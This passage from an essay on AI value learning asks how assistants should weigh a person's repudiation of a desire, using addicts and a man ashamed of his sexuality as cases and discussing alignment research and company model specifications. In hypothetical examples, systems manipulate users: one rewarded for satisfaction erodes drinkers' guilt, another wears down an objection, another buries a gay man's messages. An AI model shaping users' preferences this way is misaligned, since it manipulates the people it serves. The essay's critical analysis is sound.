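A learner should also treat an addict's refusal of a commitment as evidence. If he complains to his friend but refuses the deposit scheme, the probability that he doesn't value the drug falls from 0.61 to 0.45. This inference requires that he knew about the scheme and could afford it, which we often can't assume about real addicts.

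In this example, treating the man's statement as decisive means setting the chance of a false repudiation to 0 instead of 0.3. If nobody who valued the drug would ever say he wished he didn't want it, then one such statement makes the learner certain that the man doesn't value it. No later evidence can change this, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Even if the man used the drug every day for thirty years and said he had repudiated it only to please his mother, the learner would still be certain. The learner can be confident without setting the chance to zero. To be 95% sure after ten uses and one statement, it would have to assume that only about one in forty men who value the drug would say this.

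Even if repudiating a craving is part of what determines a person's values, a value learner has only the person's statement, so it would still need to estimate how often people make such statements without repudiating anything.

A learner can also go wrong by treating repeated statements as independent. If the man says the same thing ten times, such a learner becomes more than 99.9% sure that he doesn't value the drug. But a man who says it to please his mother will probably keep saying it to her. Suppose that three in ten men who value the drug always say it, as do eight in ten who don't value it, and the rest of both groups never do. Ten statements then give no more evidence than one, and the learner should stay at 0.61. When the man says it to the judge, counting ten statements as independent would raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.69 only because the court kept asking.

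The same caution applies to the ten uses, which are much weaker evidence if they all happened in one bad fortnight. Statements provide more evidence when the man makes them in different circumstances, for example to a friend who uses the drug as well as to one who disapproves of it.

### Asking people to reflect

A learner can ask people to think about what they value instead of waiting for such remarks. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that does this, though not with addicts. They asked 21 people to teach the system what "respectful" behaviour meant to them in a simple computer game where four characters each own an orchard and the main character moves around picking apples.

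The system shows a person a few varied games and asks whether the character behaved respectfully and why. It then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the same studies, gives an example in which the system guesses that she cares whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggests that she might also consider whether it picks up rubbish or steals apples. She can revise her definition of respectful behaviour and go through the games again. The system then asks about the games where its predictions are least certain, and a language model uses the whole conversation to predict her verdicts on new ones.

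These predictions had an average balanced accuracy of 68%, where guessing would score 50%. A version that collected people's explanations but left out the reflective exchange scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the two versions scored 65% and 53%. With so few people, the true gain there could plausibly be anything from 4 to 27 points.

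Reflection wasn't always the best method. The researchers also trained simple neural networks on 30 labelled examples from each person, without any conversation. These networks scored 59% in the apple game but 79% in the car dilemmas, well above the reflective system, which had used only six examples.

It is harder to say whether the conversations revealed people's values or changed them. Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions shaped some participants' definitions of respect, and they regard this as a benefit of reflection. But participants judged the test games after the conversation, so the reflective system may have done better partly because it had a record of the conversation that influenced their answers. If a similar system asked an addict about his craving and suggested he also consider his health and his children, it might help him think. It would also have supplied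 part of the answer, so it shouldn't treat his reply as independent of its suggestions.

Interviewing people may not produce something they like better. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview 40% of the time and a standard feed 38% of the time. They tended to feel more strongly about the interview feed, whether they liked it or disliked it. Those who valued it most had distinct preferences that they had previously failed to communicate. The unwilling addict may be a bit like them, since his behaviour gives a wrong impression of what he values.

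### Recommenders that separate impulse from considered use

Recommender designers face a milder version of the addict's problem, because people regret much of what they watch and read. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to serve users with inconsistent preferences but can observe only how much they use it. In this model, users can have long sessions that do them very little good, and changes to the platform can steadily increase use until users suddenly quit altogether. Whether more use makes users happier depends on how the content is changing, so the platform can't tell from the amount of use alone.

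Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied such conflicts in Americans aged 18 to 24. Of the 38 people who passed their other checks, 34 showed a gap between the news they said they preferred and the posts they engaged with. The researchers excluded the four who showed no gap and analysed interviews with 20 of the rest. These participants wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, and they mostly blamed the platforms' rankings.

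The researchers asked participants to design a feed for an imaginary person, to discourage answers that merely sounded respectable. Participants found the resulting feeds more satisfying and better in quality than one built to maximise engagement. This method avoids that bias but may introduce another, since people may want a stranger to read more serious news than they want to read themselves.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, turn the distinction into an observation model. For each user, a film or video has an enrichment score, which is the value he gets from it, and a temptation score, which is its immediate appeal. His choices and his later ratings each depend on a weighted average of the two. Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment has more weight in ratings than in choices, because rating usually involves more reflection. They tested the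 method on simulated users and on MovieLens, a collection of real film ratings, where it did better than methods that ignored temptation. One comparison method recommended the most enriching items, which can fail because people don't always watch what they are offered. For example, one of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

What a value learner infers depends heavily on what it assumes about ratings, as another invented example shows. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in a man's choices and 0.8 in his ratings, and temptation makes up the rest. If a video scores 7 out of 10 based on his choices and 4 based on his rating, its enrichment is 2.8 and its temptation is 8.8, so he watches it on impulse and gets little from it. If we swap the weights, making his choices the more considered signal, the same scores give an enrichment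 of 8.2 and a temptation of 2.2, so he gets a lot from the video and is merely embarrassed to say so. Both accounts fit his choices and ratings equally well, so someone has to decide on other grounds which to trust.

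## Whether repudiation should be decisive for a value learner

A designer has to decide how much each of a person's signals counts, and the simplest way to handle a repudiation is to treat it as decisive. Once someone says he wishes he didn't want something, the learner infers that he doesn't value it and stops serving the desire, however often he acts on it. Suppose a man who drinks every evening tells the shopping assistant on his phone that he wishes he didn't want to drink. The assistant stops suggesting wine, and it doesn't start again when he buys some himself.

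### Reasons to let repudiation decide

This rule respects the man's own view of his drinking. If the assistant went by his purchases, it would serve a craving he rejects, and if it went by its designers' opinion of drink, it would replace his judgement with theirs. The rule also protects people whose tastes the designers dislike, since a man who drinks and sees nothing wrong with it would still get his wine.

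Treating repudiation as decisive also stops a system from feeding compulsions. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that recommenders tuned to keep people on a platform can trap them in compulsive scrolling that erodes their deeper goals. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American election, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. That suggests much of their Facebook use did them little good, though it doesn't show that they had repudiated it.

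The most ambitious argument is that not valuing something consists in repudiating the desire for it. If valuing is desiring to desire, as Lewis held, a learner that lets repudiation decide is only applying the definition. Frankfurt's theory gives less support, because it implies only that the unwilling addict's craving isn't his own. We would have to add that a learner should serve only desires that are a person's own.

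There is also a practical argument that doesn't depend on any theory of valuing. In many countries, gamblers can ask casinos to bar them. The casino then turns them away because they asked, without trying to work out whether they really value roulette. Similarly, an assistant could treat a person's request as decisive for what it does without concluding anything about what he values. This rule is much easier to defend than the original one, but it covers only requests to the assistant, so it wouldn't apply to a man who tells a friend "I wish I didn't want it."

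### From extrapolated volition to company documents

The idea that a machine should follow our considered wishes rather than our impulses predates today's value learners. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were", to the extent that those wishes agreed. The quoted condition brings in second-order desires. An unwilling addict wishes he were someone whose craving didn't move him, so the system would consider what that person would want, which is presumably to be sober.

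The conditions probably all lead to the same result for the addict, but they may conflict for the man whose congregation taught him that his attraction to men is evil. If he knew more, he might stop believing that the devil caused it, but if he were more the person he wishes he were, he would no longer feel it. The result could depend on which change the system applied first. Yudkowsky adds that the system should extrapolate as people would wish it to, but this man's wishes about how to extrapolate may come from the same teaching.

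In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel compared AI systems that follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These systems could respond to the drinker in different ways, since he orders wine and buys it regularly, but might not want it if he were fully informed and rational, and would be healthier without it. Gabriel concluded that, because people disagree about morality, the main task is to find fair principles for AI that can receive "reflective endorsement" from people with different moral beliefs. This endorsement applies to principles rather than to a person's own desires, so people might reflectively endorse a principle that lets adults have whatever they ask for, including what they crave.

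Something like the reflective test now appears in the instructions that companies write for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic counts a user's reliance on a model as acceptable if it is of a kind that "a person would endorse on reflection". A user who wants a working program but doesn't want to learn how to write one can therefore rely on the model, but the case is different if he has said that he wants to improve his own skills. Anthropic adds that people return to a trusted friend because the friend does them good, not because they feel compelled to.

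This test is weaker than letting repudiation decide, because it concerns what a person *would* endorse, so a hasty or frightened repudiation needn't count. Endorsement isn't decisive either, because Anthropic also wants Claude to treat reliance differently where it can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in the person's interest. Someone who is delighted to spend every evening talking to Claude and has stopped seeing his friends might endorse his reliance even if it isn't in his interest. Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

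OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for OpenAI's models, said the company aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" so far as this was safe and feasible. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec commits the company to optimising responses for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying this to a lonely man who talks to a chatbot until three every morning requires deciding whether that time benefits him, and "user benefit" could mean either what he would endorse or what is good for him.

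OpenAI also says its models should follow instructions in a ranked order, with OpenAI's own above those of developers and users, and should not decide which to obey by their own view of what is good for society. That ranking can't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same user. For example, the drinker may tell his assistant on Monday morning never to help him buy alcohol, then ask it on Friday night to find a shop that is still open.

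Both companies say their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the documents are evidence of what the companies intend and not of what happens to heavy users.

### Moods, pressure and shame

A value learner that treats a repudiation as conclusive can't correct itself if the repudiation was short-lived or insincere. The drinker may have spoken with a hangover, and a week later he may be enjoying a glass of wine with his sister. Or he may have spoken because his wife was listening. Treating repudiations as conclusive would also give people a new reason to extract them from each other. A controlling husband who knew how his wife's assistant worked could get her to tell it that she wished she didn't want to see her old friends.

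Shame is a harder problem because it can be sincere and last for decades. Suppose the man from the congregation tells his assistant that he wishes he weren't attracted to men. If the assistant treats this wish as decisive, it hides a dating app, stops recommending novels about gay characters, and puts messages from a man he likes at the bottom of the list. It may bury a letter from an old friend who left the congregation and is happily married to a man. Each step removes something that might have changed his mind. A year later his repudiation is firmer, and the assistant takes this as confirmation. The congregation's teaching now determines much of what he sees on his phone, although nobody there asked for this.

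A defender can limit the damage by adding conditions, for example that the repudiation be settled, informed and free of pressure. But the learner then has to estimate whether the conditions hold, so it is weighing evidence again. The conditions also wouldn't clearly exclude this man, who has rejected his attraction steadily for most of his life. The defender could instead let a repudiation stop the assistant from promoting something, but never let it lead the assistant to work against that thing. The assistant would then stop recommending the dating app but leave the man's messages and novels alone. That would do much less harm, though it gives up the claim that the learner knows what he values.

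### Reflection that the system has shaped

A system that consults people's reflection may also have influenced it. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the usual models, a person's reward function stays the same whatever the system does. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll's group made the reward function part of the situation the system acts on, so an action can change what the person will want tomorrow as well as what he gets today.

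Someone then has to decide which of the person's successive reward functions should be used to judge the result. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll's group showed that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Methods that learn from demonstrations favour the person's early preferences. Training on human ratings favours later ones, which the system may have influenced, and recommenders that maximise engagement favour the preferences of the moment. For the drinker, these methods could serve, respectively, his resolution on Monday, his view of the week on Sunday, or his craving on Friday.

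Carroll's group also considered a very cautious criterion, which allows a system to do only what is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person might have. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that in practice it would often be the only option that does. If the drinker's Friday self objects to any help, the criterion would protect him from manipulation, but the system would never help him, and he would go on drinking and having the craving he rejects.

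Systems can influence people without being designed to. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. That is a much smaller change than altering a settled repudiation. Kanwal and Tran also report that making a choice tends to change people's later preferences mainly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. If so, ambivalent addicts are more at risk of being influenced than steadily unwilling ones. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for user satisfaction, and drinkers who stop feeling guilty give it better ratings. It learns to send them articles about the harm that guilt does. When it asks them six months later whether they mind their drinking, fewer of them do.

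### Constructive Alignment and the willing addict

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will change people's preferences and try to say which changes are acceptable. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. They place Frankfurt's higher-order preferences in the identity layer. The system tries to increase the person's well-being, subject to five constraints. Kanwal and Tran take well-being to include both flourishing and getting what one prefers.

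The constraint they call reflective endorsement does the work that repudiation would do in a simpler rule. It allows a course of events only if

**D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε**

Here τ is everything that happened between the person and the system, and θ_T is his preferences at the final time T. D measures how dissatisfied he then is with what happened. It is high if he would prefer some readily available alternative. The tolerance ε is how much dissatisfaction the designers will accept.

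The choice of T matters a good deal. If the assistant helps the drinker stay sober all week, he may reject its help if the evaluation falls on Friday night but be grateful if it falls on Saturday morning. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time, and that they chose a fixed end point for simplicity.

A longer period wouldn't change the result for the willing addict, who approves of his addiction throughout. The system meets the constraint if it leaves him alone and he ends up satisfied, but also if it talks him out of his addiction and he ends up delighted to be sober. Only a failed attempt would leave him resentful. The constraint therefore permits any transformation thorough enough that he ends up approving of it.

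Two of the other constraints might be expected to help. Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's layers of preference, and bounded influence limits how far the system moves his preferences from where they would otherwise have been. An example with invented numbers shows how they apply to the unwilling drinker. Suppose his short-term wants would have him drink on 90% of evenings and his values on 10%. We can measure each day's conflict as the difference, which starts at 0.8, and add it up over ten days. One system weakens his craving by 8 percentage points a day, starting after the first day. Another leaves the craving alone and weakens his objection at the same rate.

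| What the system does | Total conflict over ten days | Total influence over ten days | Does he endorse the result at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 8.0 | 0 | No, if help was available |
| Weakens his craving | 4.4 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Weakens his objection | 4.4 | 3.6 | Yes |

The last two systems get the same scores, though one helped him get what he wanted and the other taught him to stop wanting it. Wearing down his objection faster would make this worse, because a system that did so in two days would leave him with less conflict than one that took ten days to cure him.

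The remaining constraints do better. The fourth forbids a system from increasing the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend, so it couldn't tell him that his liver was safe, though it could still use true remarks and cheerful company. The fifth requires it to keep his options open when it is unsure what he wants, which counts against entrenching an addiction, as does the estimate of his well-being. But these considerations count against the second system because alcohol dependence narrows or damages a life, and his approval at the end plays no part in that judgement.

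Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing a system with doing nothing is a good way to limit manipulation but isn't enough where people's preferences already encode harm, and they give addiction as an example. They add that deciding which changes are improvements requires further normative commitments. They don't make those commitments for the willing addict, so the designer still has to.

### Looking for the reasons behind a preference

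Other researchers think it is a mistake to treat preferences of any order as basic. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A learner that recorded only the drinker's preferences, including his second-order ones, would miss his reasons for them.

Because preferences also change over time and between contexts, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think a general-purpose assistant should aim to satisfy them. They think it should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which everyone relevant should help to negotiate. On this view, the weight of a repudiation might depend on who hears it. This fits ordinary practice, since we don't expect a wine merchant's website to act on a customer's confession to his friend, but we expect his doctor to take it seriously. But standards for a role can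 embody a community's prejudices. If the man's congregation negotiated the standards for its members' assistants, those standards might require the assistants to discourage love between men.

Edelman and colleagues want learners to use "thick models of value", which build in some account of what a value is and how values support each other. They say a simple ranking of options can reflect impulse buying, social pressure and addiction as easily as values. They recognise that others have tried to fix this with preferences about preferences, or by excluding choices made in conditions such as addiction. But they object that somebody has to decide which conditions to exclude, and that preferences can't settle this. If they are right, treating repudiation as decisive is less neutral than it looks, because the designer has already decided that a person's rejection of a desire counts for more than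 the desire.

One existing method is to ask people what they pay attention to when they choose. Edelman and colleagues describe a study in which Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some first said that ChatGPT should tell her not to have one because the Bible forbids it. After reflection, they said they cared about whether she could talk to trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. The researchers treated values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely means to something else. Participants also judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair. This shows that people accepted the method,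 but not that it identified what they valued.

An interviewer using this method might find that the man from the congregation cares about being honest before God and being close to someone. Neither value requires him to reject love with a man, and he might notice this himself. The interviewer could also find out whether the drinker pays attention to the taste of the wine, the relief, or his children watching him pour.

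The weakness of this approach is that Edelman and colleagues start by trying to separate what "most people would recognize as legitimate values" from tastes, fads and addictions. That seems to rule out the contented addict's desire as a value before anyone interviews him. The experiments on the true self suggest that people more readily credit others with values they themselves approve of, and in many places most people wouldn't have recognised love between men as legitimate. Edelman and colleagues reply in effect that they constrain the form of values and leave their content open. But filtering out addictions already restricts the content. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

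### Three rules and four people

An assistant could follow one of three rules. It could always treat repudiation as decisive, weigh it with other evidence, or treat it as a reason to ask the person a question. The table shows what each rule would mean for four people.

| Person | Repudiation always wins | Repudiation is weighted evidence | Repudiation prompts a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily unwilling addict | The assistant stops serving his craving at once | It may stop at first, then resume as his drug use accumulates | He confirms what he said, perhaps many times |
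| Contented addict | He repudiates nothing, so it goes on serving the craving | It concludes that he values the drug | It never asks |
| Addict whose view shifts with craving | It depends whether tonight's change of mind cancels this morning's repudiation | It depends how much each hour counts | Her answer depends on when it asks |
| Person ashamed of his sexuality | It helps him to suppress his attraction | It doubts him only if its designers allowed for shame | He may repeat what he was taught, or begin to question it |

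The first rule suits the steadily unwilling addict best. The second can fail him just because the learner keeps watching him use the drug. On the invented probabilities used earlier, a learner that has heard him complain once to a friend and then watches another thirty days of use, counting each day as independent evidence, would lower its estimate that he doesn't value the drug from 0.61 to 0.23, even though he hasn't changed his mind. Designers can prevent this by limiting how much repeated use counts, which they should do anyway if the craving makes each day's use almost certain.

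None of the rules helps the contented addict, because they apply only when someone repudiates a desire. The assistant could question anyone who drinks heavily, but it would then be acting on the designers' view of drinking. A better safeguard would be a dated record of his attitudes. If he was content before the assistant arrived, the assistant didn't cause his contentment. If he complained about his drinking every week until the assistant began suggesting bars, someone should review its suggestions.

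The third person needs a rule about time. If any repudiation binds her forever, she can never reconsider, and if her latest statement always decides, the assistant will give in at the moment she wanted its help. The assistant could avoid both problems by acting on a repudiation immediately but waiting a day before accepting a withdrawal. She would still be free to walk to the shop. If the assistant asks her instead, it should ask in the morning and ask about exceptions, because on Levy's account she relapses by deciding that tonight is a special case. She can then say which occasions count, perhaps her sister's wedding but not a stressful day at work, and the assistant can remind her of her answer in the evening.

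The ashamed man's answer may depend heavily on how the question is worded. Kanwal and Tran note that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many survive than when they hear how many die, and they think that asking for a preference already influences it. "Would you like help with these feelings?" invites him to describe himself as ill. "What would be bad about acting on them?" is also a leading question, but it asks for a reason that he can then examine. Edelman and colleagues argue that clarifying questions only postpone the difficulty unless the designers have some view of what would count as an adequate answer. Without one, the assistant can't tell whether "because it's wicked" is the man's own judgement or a phrase he picked up from a preacher, and it has no basis for choosing its next question.

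He may also share his phone with his parents or his wife. If they saw a message asking how he feels about men, he could lose his home, so a question that is harmless for the drinker may be dangerous for him. The assistant could hide the dating app because he asked, leave his friend's letter where he will find it, and not record that he doesn't value love with a man.
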